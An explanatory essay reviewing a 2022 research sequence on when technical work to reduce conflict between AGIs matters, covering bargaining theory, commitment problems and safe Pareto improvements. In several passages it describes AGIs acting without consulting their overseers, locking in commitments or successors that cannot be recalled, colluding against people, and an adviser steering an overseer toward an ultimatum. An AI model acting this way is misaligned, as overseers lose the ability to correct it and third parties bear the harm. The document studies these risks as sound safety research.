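# Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on when technical work to reduce AGI conflict matters

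## What the sequence asks and how its argument is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least roughly as capable as people across most tasks. Rival companies or states may build several such systems, and these may have conflicting goals. People with conflicting goals bargain, but sometimes they fight wars that leave everyone worse off than a deal would have. A small field of research tries to prevent similar conflicts between AGIs.

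In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked whether such work adds anything to general progress in capabilities and alignment. There are two obvious reasons to think it might not. Very capable systems might work out for themselves how to settle disputes. And if AGIs are intent-aligned, meaning that each tries to do what its overseers (the humans it acts for) want, they might stay out of wars simply because their overseers do not want wars.

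The sequence appeared in September 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. Jesse Clifton worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale ("s-risks"). The sequence has an introduction, a post on when AGIs would fight, and a post on whether intent alignment is sufficient or necessary to stop them. The introduction, which is also on the Center's own site, is a shortened version of a draft report. Clifton and colleagues admit that it is mostly definitions and has few concrete examples.

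### The research agendas behind it

Three research agendas from 2020 prompted the question. One of them, from the same organisation, was *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). It proposed research on preventing "cooperation failures" between actors equipped with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These failures include war, coercion, and social dilemmas, where each party's self-interest can leave everyone worse off. Clifton worried that the losses from a failed bargain may grow with the power of the bargainers. Clifton also worried that machines may be able to bind themselves to promises and threats, rewrite themselves or build successors, and model one another, all in ways that people and states cannot.

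In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed 29 research directions that might help humanity survive AI, and sorted them by how many people delegate to how many AI systems. The hardest group involves many people and many AI systems. A few months later, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) judged how far work in various existing research areas might reduce existential risk. Critch had mostly formed these views while writing ARCHES.

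The remaining agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), gave the field of Cooperative AI its name and defined it as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It groups the abilities that cooperation requires under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In one of its examples of commitment, a driver wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second driver would make room, but only if the first can commit to moving on and not staying in that lane. Neither driver has to become kinder for this to work. Clifton and colleagues likewise stress that the field aims to make agents better at cooperating with their preferences held fixed, not to make them prosocial.

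Clifton and colleagues treat the three agendas as proposals about priorities, which they take to rest on two premises. The first is that conflict between AGIs could destroy a great deal of value. The second is that working on conflict specifically is a good way to reduce that risk. This reading fits Clifton's own agenda better than it fits ARCHES, since Critch and Krueger explicitly decline to rank their directions. Clifton and colleagues give wars between AGIs, or even between different civilisations, as examples of what could go wrong. They assume that the expected losses are large enough to deserve attention and focus on the second premise.

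### "Costly" and "unendorsed"

The sequence uses "costly" in two senses. A conflict is costly by *our* lights if it is bad by human standards, for instance because it uses up resources that could have gone into things people value. Clifton and colleagues mean this kind of conflict when they write "conflict" with no qualifier. A conflict is costly by the *AGIs'* lights if all the AGIs in the dispute would prefer some other outcome. In the second post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes this in economists' terms as inefficiency after the fact. The two senses will usually coincide, but it is logically possible for them to differ.

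An example from Clifton's 2020 agenda makes the second sense precise. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting costs each side *c*. The expected value of war is therefore *pd − c* for the first country and *(1 − p)d − c* for the second. If both trust a war simulator in which the first country wins with probability *p*, they can instead let one run of it decide who gets the territory. The expected values are then *pd* and *(1 − p)d*. War is costly by both countries' lights because both expect to do better by using the simulator.

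One country's taste for war rules out a deal that both sides prefer to fighting only if it outweighs what the war costs the other side. Let *d* be 100, *p* be 0.6 and *c* be 10, so that war is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40. Now suppose the first country gets a bonus of 5 from war instead of a cost. War is then worth 65 to it, but both sides still do better with a lottery that gives it a 68 per cent chance of the territory, which is worth 68 and 32. If the bonus is 15, no deal is possible, because the first country will not take less than 75 and the second will not take less than 30, which adds up to more than the 100 available.

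Clifton and colleagues also define "unendorsed conflict" as conflict that AGIs cause through a series of decisions that none of their human overseers would endorse after an appropriate process of reflection. They need a concept like this because they want to compare research on conflict-specific changes to AI systems with research on intent alignment, and neither helps when an overseer still wants the conflict after reflection.

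Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni concede in a footnote that their definition of unendorsed conflict is vague and that there are "thorny issues" about what endorsement on reflection amounts to. They therefore stick to examples where the behaviour would obviously fail the test, even if the overseers approved of it at the time. That seems fair enough for an argument about what is possible, but it would be less adequate for estimating how much future conflict will be unendorsed. The word "none" also narrows the definition more than one might notice. If the leaders on one side would on reflection stand by their war of aggression, the war is not "unendorsed", however much the victims object.

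### The four claims

The argument runs on four claims, to which Clifton and colleagues give names:

- *Conflict isn't Costly.* Conflict is not costly by the AGIs' lights: no available outcome is one that all of them would prefer to fighting.
- *Capabilities aren't Sufficient.* AGIs capable enough to get into a conflict that is costly for them would not thereby be capable enough to avoid it.
- *Intent Alignment isn't Sufficient.* Intent alignment, together with the capabilities that aligned systems would very likely have, is not enough to avoid unendorsed conflict.
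- *Intent Alignment isn't Necessary.* Even if intent alignment fails, people can still do something to an AI system that lowers the risk of conflict.

The thesis under examination is that technical work specific to conflict reduction makes a difference. It can be true only if

(Conflict isn't Costly **or** Capabilities aren't Sufficient) **and** (Intent Alignment isn't Sufficient **or** Intent Alignment isn't Necessary).

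Suppose both claims in the first bracket are false. Then whenever AGIs could fight, there is an alternative they all prefer and are able to carry out. They will avoid conflict without help, so there is no conflict for researchers to reduce.

Suppose instead that the second bracket fails, so that intent alignment is both sufficient and necessary. Successful alignment would then leave no unendorsed conflict, and without it nobody could influence how the AGIs fight. Research on conflict would change nothing in either case, so the sensible course would be to work on alignment.

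The brackets are less independent than the layout suggests. If intent-aligned AGIs end up in unendorsed conflict, then some AGIs have failed to avoid conflict, and by the sequence's own reasoning one of the claims in the first bracket must hold. The fourth claim also implies this, since nobody can lower a risk that does not exist. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second bracket. The first is still worth including separately, because many people believe that sufficiently clever agents would never fight, and that belief deserves an answer.

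Allan Dafoe, a founder of the Cooperative AI Foundation who has also been Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, coined the phrase "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for that belief. It holds that AI systems that are advanced enough will be "extremely capable at cooperating" with their peers, a phrase Clifton and colleagues quote from private communication with him. The hypothesis concerns AI that has reached that level, whereas Capabilities aren't Sufficient concerns AGIs at whatever stage they first become able to start a ruinous conflict. They could both be true if AGIs become able to fight before they become able to make peace.

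The fourth claim concerns worlds in which alignment has failed. Clifton and colleagues argue that some outcomes are worse than extinction, and that preventing conflict among misaligned AGIs could make those outcomes less likely. How much weight a reader gives this claim will depend heavily on how much they care about s-risks. Clifton and colleagues say that the case for working on AGI conflict seems stronger for people who prioritize s-risks.

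The posts contain two slips. The caption under the introduction's diagram of the argument lists two ways to meet the first condition, the second being that AGIs "will be able to avoid costly conflict". This should say "unable", since AGIs being able to avoid costly conflict would count against the thesis. In the second post, Clifton describes the case where no outcome exists that all parties prefer to conflict, and says this makes "Conflict isn't Costly" false, when it actually makes the claim true.

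The main statement of the conditions, that conflict reduction "won't make a difference if the following conditions don't hold", is hard to parse, though not wrong. It could mean that one failed condition is enough or that both have to fail. A reader on the forum suggested a clearer version, that conflict reduction will make a difference *only if* both conditions hold.

"Only if" makes the four claims necessary but not sufficient. All four could be true and the research could still be a waste of money, for example because nobody finds an intervention that works or because the dangerous scenarios are very rare. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect serious critics to accept that conflict work *could* matter, but to disagree about how likely and how large the various conflicts are, how far an AI must be aligned before anyone can intervene on it, and how well the interventions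 work compared with ordinary alignment research.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni liken their position to the early case for worrying about misaligned AI, when writers such as Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* had to show that a highly intelligent system could have bad goals. More detailed technical reasons to expect misalignment came later.

### What counts as conflict work

Clifton and colleagues have three classes of technical intervention in mind.

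| Class of intervention | Examples |
|---|---|
| Improving cooperative capabilities (Cooperative AI) | Tools that let AI systems inspect one another, to reduce the uncertainty that contributes to conflict; conditional commitments and bargaining protocols, to reduce the risk of miscoordination |
| Improving AI systems' understanding of humans' cooperation-relevant preferences | Methods of learning preferences that correct for biases which impede cooperation, such as the "fixed-pie error" |
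| Shaping AI systems' own cooperation-relevant preferences | Training environments that do not select for conflict-seeking preferences such as spite |

The fixed-pie error is a negotiator's mistaken belief that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. An AI that learns what its overseer wants by watching the overseer negotiate could mistake this error for a real preference and turn down deals the overseer would have welcomed. This kind of work is close to ordinary alignment research, and one could argue about which budget it belongs to. The other two classes of work are easier to distinguish from alignment research.

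Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider only technical work, so they leave out treaties, regulation and other forms of governance. They also leave out wars that human overseers knowingly order without justification, which are a problem of human motives. The omission most likely to change the verdict is collusion. AIs that are better at cooperating with each other may also be better at cooperating against people. Clifton and colleagues say that an overall assessment of their proposals should take this into account, but they do not attempt one. Dafoe and colleagues had already devoted a section of their paper to such downsides, including exclusion, collusion and coercion.

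### Conflict between AI systems as described in 2025

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) bring collusion back into the classification in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report with 44 authors, including Clifton. They divide failures among AI systems into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to act together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people would rather they did not.

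The 2022 sequence treats miscoordination as one cause of conflict between agents whose preferences differ, while the 2025 report treats it as a separate failure and illustrates it with an original experiment. The experimenters trained one language model on American rules for letting an emergency vehicle through, which call for pulling over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which call for pulling left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the clash, the results can't be used to estimate how common such failures will be. But the example clearly shows miscoordination without differing preferences, since both models had the same goal of letting the vehicle pass.

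Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome between agents with partly opposed interests that is off the Pareto frontier, so at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. This definition is very close to "costly by the AGIs' lights". It covers war, lawsuits and overfishing. They cite GovSim, a test in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so the figure is poor evidence about AGI.

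The newer definition excludes the case that Clifton and colleagues call "Conflict isn't Costly". If no alternative to a war would benefit one side without hurting another, the war is on the Pareto frontier. It would therefore not count as conflict, however terrible it was for everyone else. The 2022 sequence can still cover such a war, because it starts from what we would consider costly.

The two texts largely agree on alignment. Under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond and colleagues write that even capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. This claim is broader than the one in "Intent Alignment isn't Sufficient", which covers only conflicts that no overseer would endorse. They accept, though, that AI agents can do less to help when the people behind them are badly at odds. They think miscoordination will tend to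 go away as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict may get worse, however, because it stems from the agents' objectives, which more capable agents will be better at pursuing.

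## Why highly capable AGIs might still fight

According to the claim Capabilities aren't Sufficient, AGIs that are capable enough to start a ruinous conflict may not be capable enough to avoid it. Defending this claim requires explaining how clever agents could miss a deal that would suit all of them. Political scientists face the same problem with states. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) illustrated it with two parties who can either split $100 in any way they agree on or fight for the whole sum. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

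Fearon thought that most of the usual explanations for war don't explain why states fight instead of making a deal. States can make a deal even without a world government to stop them from attacking each other, and a leader who expects to gain from a war may expect to gain more from a settlement. Fearon found two good explanations, private information and the inability to commit, and a weaker one, indivisible goods. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni apply the two good ones to AGIs and add miscoordination.

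### Private information

Private information is what one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. Suppose two AGIs, A and B, contest a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. A would beat a weak B 80 per cent of the time and a strong B 40 per cent of the time. War is therefore worth 10 to a weak B and 50 to a strong B, so a weak B will give up as much as 90 to avoid it, and a strong B no more than 50.

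A makes one demand, which B can accept or refuse. If A demands 50, B always accepts. If A demands 90, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, and war is worth only 30 to A. When B is equally likely to be weak or strong, demanding 90 gets A an average of 60, which is better than a certain 50. So A demands 90, and war happens half the time. A would take this gamble whenever it thought the chance of a strong B was below two thirds.

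A strong B can't solve this by announcing its strength, since a weak B would make the same announcement to get 50 instead of 10. This is why Fearon insists that ignorance alone doesn't explain war, and that one also has to explain why the parties remain ignorant.

If B could prove its strength, A would demand 90 from a weak B and 50 from a strong one, and they would never fight. A's average payoff would rise from 60 to 70. But a strong B would get 50 whether or not it proved its strength, because in this game the side making the demand keeps everything saved by not fighting. Even a small drawback to disclosure would be enough to stop B from disclosing. If the two bargained on more equal terms, B would get part of what was saved and would have a reason to prove its strength.

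Sometimes being able to prove their strength is enough to make parties reveal it. The strongest do so to make others back down. The next strongest then follow, because staying silent would make them look weaker than they are, and so on down the line. Economists call this "unraveling". It can fail when a party can't show its strength without also exposing a weakness.

Private information doesn't explain every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understand each other well. In 1939, Britain went to war after it became more certain about Hitler's aims. If Powell is right about such cases, AGIs that could see everything about each other might still have reasons to fight.

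### Inability to commit

Suppose A and B know each other's strength exactly, but B is growing stronger. They contest a prize that yields nothing until next year. A would win a war 80 per cent of the time this year but only 30 per cent of the time next year, and the costs are as before. War now is worth 70 to A and 10 to B. If A waits, B will be able to get 60 by fighting, so B will leave A at most 40. Both would do better than war now if B promised A 75 and kept the promise. But B would gain by breaking it once it is strong, so A attacks now.

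Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power also cause pre-emptive attacks and fights over things that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights. This is worrying if AGIs can improve or copy themselves quickly, since their relative power could then change much faster than that of states.

Indivisible goods raise a similar problem. In the territorial example from Clifton's 2020 agenda, both countries preferred a lottery, with expected values of 60 and 40, to a war, with expected values of 50 and 30. If the territory is a holy site that can't be divided, the country that loses the lottery gets nothing, but it could still expect 50 or 30 from fighting, depending on which country it is. The lottery therefore prevents war only if both countries can commit to accepting the result.

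Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Fearon had already doubted indivisibility as an explanation for conflict, since parties can usually pay each other or take turns. They can also use lotteries, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

The post is less consistent about indivisible goods. The main text treats the holy site as a commitment problem. A footnote, however, claims that wars over indivisible goods are not inefficient for the parties, which would put them under "Conflict isn't Costly". The appendix then lists indivisibility, where the parties can't randomise, among the causes of inefficient conflict. The sensible reading is that indivisibility is a commitment problem if a lottery is possible but not binding. If no lottery is possible, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to war.

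### Miscoordination

Agents that can make binding commitments may still fight if they commit to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B must each commit to demanding either 60 or 40 of a prize worth 100, without knowing what the other will do. If one demands 60 and the other 40, both get what they demanded. If both demand 40, they split the prize evenly. If both demand 60, they fight and end up with 10 each.

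Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B demanding 60. On average, A gets 60 − 50*q* from demanding 60 and 50 − 10*q* from demanding 40, so A should demand 60 if *q* is below 25 per cent. The same is true for B. If each thinks the other is less than 25 per cent likely to demand 60, both will demand 60 and they will fight, although neither has miscalculated.

Making conflict worse for both sides reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If conflict were worth −50 to each side instead of 10, demanding 60 would still be the better choice whenever *q* was below 10 per cent.

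Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worried that agents that choose entirely by expected consequences may want to commit as early as possible, so that others have to adapt to them. Commitments made too soon can be disastrous.

### Is the list complete?

Clifton believes that, apart from a few implausible cases, these three causes cover every way expected utility maximisers can end up in a conflict that is costly for all of them. The argument, which Clifton describes as informal, starts from equilibrium, a situation where each party's strategy is its best reply to the others'. It relies on a theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. If parties have no private information, can make conditional commitments and can act on a shared random signal, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every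 equilibrium is wasteful, either some party has private information, or the parties can't make conditional commitments or can't act on a shared random signal.

The parties may also fail to reach a good equilibrium that exists. They could get stuck in a bad one, like two hunters who both chase hares because neither trusts the other to help catch a stag, or they could be wrong about each other's strategies and not be in equilibrium at all, as in the example with demands of 60. Fearon's list omits miscoordination because, as Clifton reads him, Fearon assumes that the parties will find an efficient equilibrium if there is one. The last item on Clifton's list is an agent that refuses to cooperate because it suspects that its counterpart punishes cooperators and spares those who never cooperate.

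This argument seems to have a gap, because two AGIs with the same evidence could start from different prior beliefs and each be sure it would win. Each would then value war over Fearon's $100 at $80, so no split would satisfy both. Fearon rules this out by adopting John Harsanyi's view that rational agents with the same information hold the same beliefs. Clifton requires only that agents maximise expected utility as they judge it, which allows such disagreements. The AGIs could still settle the matter with a simulated war, since each would expect to win that too, but only if they trusted the simulator and could commit to accepting the result.

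### How AGIs might disclose and commit

AGIs may be able to prove things to each other that states cannot. Clifton suggests that an AGI could copy itself and let its counterparts inspect the copy until they are satisfied about what commitments it has made. AGIs could also commit to a treaty through a "value handshake", which means building a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty.

The theory behind this comes from games between computer programs that can read one another's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the players can avoid mutual defection by submitting programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves and defect against everything else.

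*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended the idea to agents with secrets. In its example, a country could avoid war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The rival won't attack a place at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it will attack if it learns which place is weak. The country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if it is strong but its rival thinks that unlikely, they go to war.

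Conditional disclosure would solve this, because the country would reveal its secrets only to a rival whose commitments rule out abusing them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability always have an efficient equilibrium available.

They also describe programs that could do it. If each program checked what the others would do before acting, the checking could go on forever. To prevent this, the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise cooperate only if they find that the others disclose and cooperate too. This makes them slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

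The theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. There may be many, and the agents still have to choose the same one. DiGiovanni and Clifton admit that no current institution or AI system has anything like the transparency they assume. They add that separately trained AI systems may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

### What could stop them

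Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give three reasons why AGIs might not use these methods. The first is that rebuilding itself to be more transparent may take an AGI time and effort, and it could fall fatally behind if its rivals are racing ahead. The second is that early AGIs may be able to start destructive wars before they can design successors or examine one another's workings. Both problems are temporary, and they matter only if AGIs can do enormous damage before the transition ends.

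There may also be permanent computational limits. A huge AGI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that nobody could determine it without running simulations that take a lot of computation. This possibility is the most speculative of the three, and Clifton's example is set in the far future.

Miscoordination could happen even between agents with perfect powers of commitment and disclosure. Agents could reduce the danger with back-up commitments, such as an agreement to try a second bargaining procedure if their demands clash, and a third if that fails. Safe Pareto improvements are one version of this idea. They change how the parties bargain without leaving any of them worse off.

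A slightly better ability to commit could even make conflict worse. Threats may be carried out when they are credible enough to be worth making but not credible enough to work every time. Few agents bother to make threats that nobody believes, and if everybody believes them, the victims give in and nobody has to carry them out. A better ability to commit also makes clashing demands more dangerous, since an agent that can't commit to demanding 60 can still back down. Clifton's only evidence that small improvements can backfire is unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, so it is hard to know how general the result is.

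### Fake copies and divided agents

One objection to inspection is that an AGI could hand over a fake. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that an AGI can't prove that particular source code controls its behavior just by showing the code. They propose a secure box in which copies of the agents examine each other. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something that another agent refused to disclose. This protects secrets, but it doesn't prove that the copies are genuine.

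Building a successor together looks more promising, because each side can watch the work. But the sides would also have to hand over their resources to the successor, and either could hold something back. If this objection succeeds, even very capable agents may struggle to trust each other, which counts in favour of "Capabilities aren't Sufficient".

Another objection is that AGIs may not be single agents with a single set of interests. Fearon assumes that states are, but admits that this leaves out the important case of leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens. Powell describes a case where factions within a state can't commit to sharing power, which leads to fighting that unified states would have avoided. An AGI made up of many parts, or a company that runs an AGI, could have similar problems.

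One can reply by treating each faction as a separate player. Powell's case is then an ordinary commitment problem, and a faction that truly prefers war to any deal on offer falls under "Conflict isn't Costly". Clifton's list still holds, but more players have to agree.

### Would clever agents simply be fair?

Many people who think about these problems have a simple answer to clashing demands, which is to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones with a probability that rises with their unfairness. In the example with demands of 60 and 40, the fair share is 50. If B demands 60, A can accept with a probability just below 80 per cent and fight otherwise. B then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it would do better to demand the fair share.

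DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replied that this works only if nearly everybody adopts the same policy or the other side adjusts to yours. If B has already committed to demanding 60 whatever A does, A's policy leads to conflict about a fifth of the time. A doesn't adjust to B because it doesn't want B to exploit it, and B may reason the same way.

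DiGiovanni thinks much of the optimism comes from confusing what is best in hindsight with what is best under uncertainty. After a war, both sides can see a deal that would have been better. But when they chose their demands, they didn't know what the other would do, and if they had waited to find out, they would have lost the chance to influence the bargain. DiGiovanni also thinks people mistake bargaining for a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would gladly move to mutual cooperation, and better technology for making commitments can get them there, but bargainers each want a different deal.

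Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that two sides who disagree about what is fair could, instead of fighting, make a series of offers that are worse for both of them, until they meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than war. Neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni accepts this, provided that both sides take part. But one side may fear that the other will demand more once war is ruled out, and so may refuse to take part. The other could promise not to demand more, but would have to prove how it would have behaved in circumstances that never arose.

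Another hope, from decision theory, is that agents could be "updateless". An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance and ignores any later information that would weaken its bargaining position, so it avoids rushing into foolish commitments. But two such agents would ignore each other's demands, which puts them back in the game with 60 and 40. The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) now opens with an April 2025 note in which its author reports a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The author now hopes only that the proposed solution will stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

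### Alice and Bob

*Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains more precisely how capable agents could end up with clashing demands. In its example, Alice and Bob are AIs that can make fully credible commitments and have overcome the problem of private information. Each picks a program to bargain on its behalf. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), one such program demands everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise insists on at least half.

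Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before he picks his own. But Alice may have written her program to demand more from anyone who looks first, reasoning that people look because they are ready to adapt. Bob must then choose between looking, which is safe but probably gets him a worse deal, and committing without looking.

He could also commit, without knowing Alice's demands, to a program that lowers its own demands if they clash with hers. But she has a reason to add a clause against that too.

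The remaining possibility is that Alice and Bob think so much alike that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. Under some decision theories, agents that reason in the same way should do this. DiGiovanni answers that sharing a decision theory isn't enough. Alice and Bob could still model the situation differently, have different evidence, or find different evidence salient. They also can't rely on each other's record, since past dealings may have been for much lower stakes.

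Alice's clauses benefit her only if agents who look at the other's program first, or build in a way to back down, tend to give in. If Bob looks at her program and insists on half anyway, her clauses cause the clash she wants to avoid. The analysis therefore gives a reason why capable agents might choose to stay ignorant of each other's plans, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would. DiGiovanni explicitly rejects the stronger view that miscoordination is inevitable.

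In 2023 he was more optimistic than his arguments might suggest. He wrote that "smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall", and he expected aggressive demands to be unusual because more agents will accept fair ones. But he disputes that anyone can be very confident of this, particularly since AGIs might become powerful enough for high-stakes bargaining before they are any good at it.

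## Why AGIs that follow their overseers' wishes might still fight

An AGI can try hard to do what its overseers want and still do it badly. For this reason, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, splits alignment into intent alignment and "capability robustness", which means performing well by the AI's own standards after deployment. An AI with both properties does nothing that people would consider bad or dangerous.

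Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni use this split to test the claim "Intent Alignment isn't Sufficient". They ask which capabilities an intent-aligned AGI needs to avoid unendorsed conflict, and whether it would have them by default. The AGI needs to be able to cooperate, for example by making credible commitments, and to understand its overseers' preferences about cooperation, such as how bad they would consider a particular war.

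They present the answer as a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to trace an accident back to the failures behind it. Intent-aligned AGIs end up in unendorsed conflict only if two things happen together:

1. The AGIs lack some cooperative capability, or misunderstand their overseers' preferences about cooperation.
2. Consulting the overseers does not prevent the conflict.

The second condition makes the claim harder to defend. An intent-aligned AGI should check with its overseers before it does anything irreversible, and starting a war is an obvious case. But the two failures may well occur together, since a race may leave AGIs no time to learn how to cooperate or to consult their overseers.

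### When asking the overseers doesn't help

An AGI may have no living overseers to consult. In their introduction on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, Clifton and colleagues mention catastrophes that leave overseers unable to stop an AGI from acting on a misunderstanding. Overseers who are still alive might also be too slow to intervene, if AGIs fight faster than people can make decisions and pausing would mean losing the war.

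An AGI might not realise that it ought to consult its overseers before committing to a demand, because the commitment can look like an ordinary bargaining move until a rival commits to an incompatible one. Or the AGI may already have handed the decision to a successor with fixed instructions, and neither it nor its overseers can recall that successor.

In all these cases the overseers would have objected if someone had asked them in time. It is harder to see what has gone wrong when they approve of what the AGI does. Suppose an overseer deploys an AGI whose design is opaque to other AGIs and can't be changed later. The AGI then meets a similar one in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they could read each other's code, each could cooperate on condition that the other did. They can't, so each does better by defecting. The AGI asks its overseer, who correctly tells it to defect.

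An overseer may approve of a fight but regret the design that made it the best option left. Clifton and colleagues count this as unendorsed conflict, because they ask what the overseer would have endorsed on reflection when the AGI was deployed. Better consultation at the moment of decision would not help, so someone has to raise the problem while the design can still be changed.

A well-aligned AGI could have warned its overseer about the design only if a sufficiently capable AGI was available when people chose it. The example also depends on the overseer having made a mistake. An overseer in a desperate race might knowingly choose an opaque design because it is quicker to build, and might stand by that choice on reflection. That overseer, at least, would then endorse the resulting conflict.

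### Misread wishes and corrupted wishes

Clifton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference that an AGI could get wrong. Object-level preferences are about outcomes, such as how bad a certain war would be. If an AGI underestimates how much its overseer minds civilian deaths, a conversation between them should correct the mistake.

The other kind, which they call meta-preferences, are about how to think, such as what advice to take and how to reflect on a complicated bargaining problem. Here, talking with the AGI may cause the damage. Suppose an overseer asks an AI adviser how to deal with a rival. The adviser thinks hawkishly about bargaining and honestly presents the considerations it finds most relevant. After weeks of this, the overseer favours an ultimatum that a different but equally honest adviser would have talked them out of. The AGI checks with the overseer before issuing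 the ultimatum, and the overseer confirms it.

This case is difficult for anyone who thinks that alignment is enough, because the adviser didn't lie or pursue a goal of its own. It is also difficult for the sequence, because someone has to say which of the two conversations was the "appropriate process of reflection". If reasonable processes lead to different answers, there may be no fact about whether the overseer would endorse the war.

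### Advice for overseers

Clifton and colleagues recommend research on how to use intent-aligned AIs in bargaining. They want to stop these AIs from locking in bad commitments early, and to protect the overseers' deliberation from corruption. One product would be a manual for overseers on how to train AI systems to avoid these failures. The manual might include advice to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. An AI that reasons about what such an agent might demand could commit to a policy before it understands the consequences.

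A manual that simply told overseers to put off binding commitments could lead them to miss some good deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty. Two countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI might both agree now that the winner will share the gains. Once they know, the winner has no reason to sign. So overseers need advice about which commitments to avoid and which to make early.

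### Making failed bargains less harmful

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since concentrated on one sort of commitment it would like AIs to be able to make. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, is about changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The usual idea is for the agents to make conflict less harmful but keep bargaining as if it were as harmful as before.

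A surrogate goal gives a rival something harmless to threaten. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy a city unless an AGI hands over some resources. The AGI's designers could have given it an additional, pointless goal, such as preventing anyone from printing a certain string of digits. If the AGI is just as likely to give in to a threat to print the digits, and printing them is slightly easier for the rival than attacking the city, the rival will prefer that threat. If the AGI refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival prints the digits and leaves the city unharmed.

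The AGI must treat the two threats alike. If it gives in less readily over the digits, the rival will go back to threatening the city, and if it gives in more readily, it invites more threats. When the rival doubts that the AGI will treat them alike, DiGiovanni suggests making the harmless threat even easier for the rival, to compensate it for the risk.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

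Simulated conflict is the other main example. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war. This is the war simulator from Clifton's 2020 agenda. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions of opposing armies as a historical precedent, although the losing army did not always withdraw.

The general theory comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They imagined people who send representatives to play a game for them and can't say how likely the representatives are to reach each outcome. Without these probabilities, the people can't tell whether a particular compromise would be better than letting the representatives play. They can still agree to change the representatives' instructions if the change improves every outcome that might result. Such a change is called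 "safe" because nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone or agree about what is fair.

### Why the demands have to stay the same

In the earlier example, two AIs must each demand 60 or 40 of a prize worth 100. A clash leaves each with 10, and demanding 60 is the better choice only if the other side is less than 25 per cent likely to do the same. If they agree on a fallback that makes a clash worth 30 to each, demanding 60 is worth 60 − 30*q* on average, where *q* is the chance that the other side demands 60. Demanding 40 is still worth 50 − 10*q*, so demanding 60 is now the better choice whenever *q* is below 50 per cent.

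This can leave both AIs worse off. If each thinks the other is 40 per cent likely to demand 60, without the fallback both demand 40 and get 50 each. With the fallback, both demand 60 and get 30 each. The fallback helps only if the AIs make the same demands they would have made without it.

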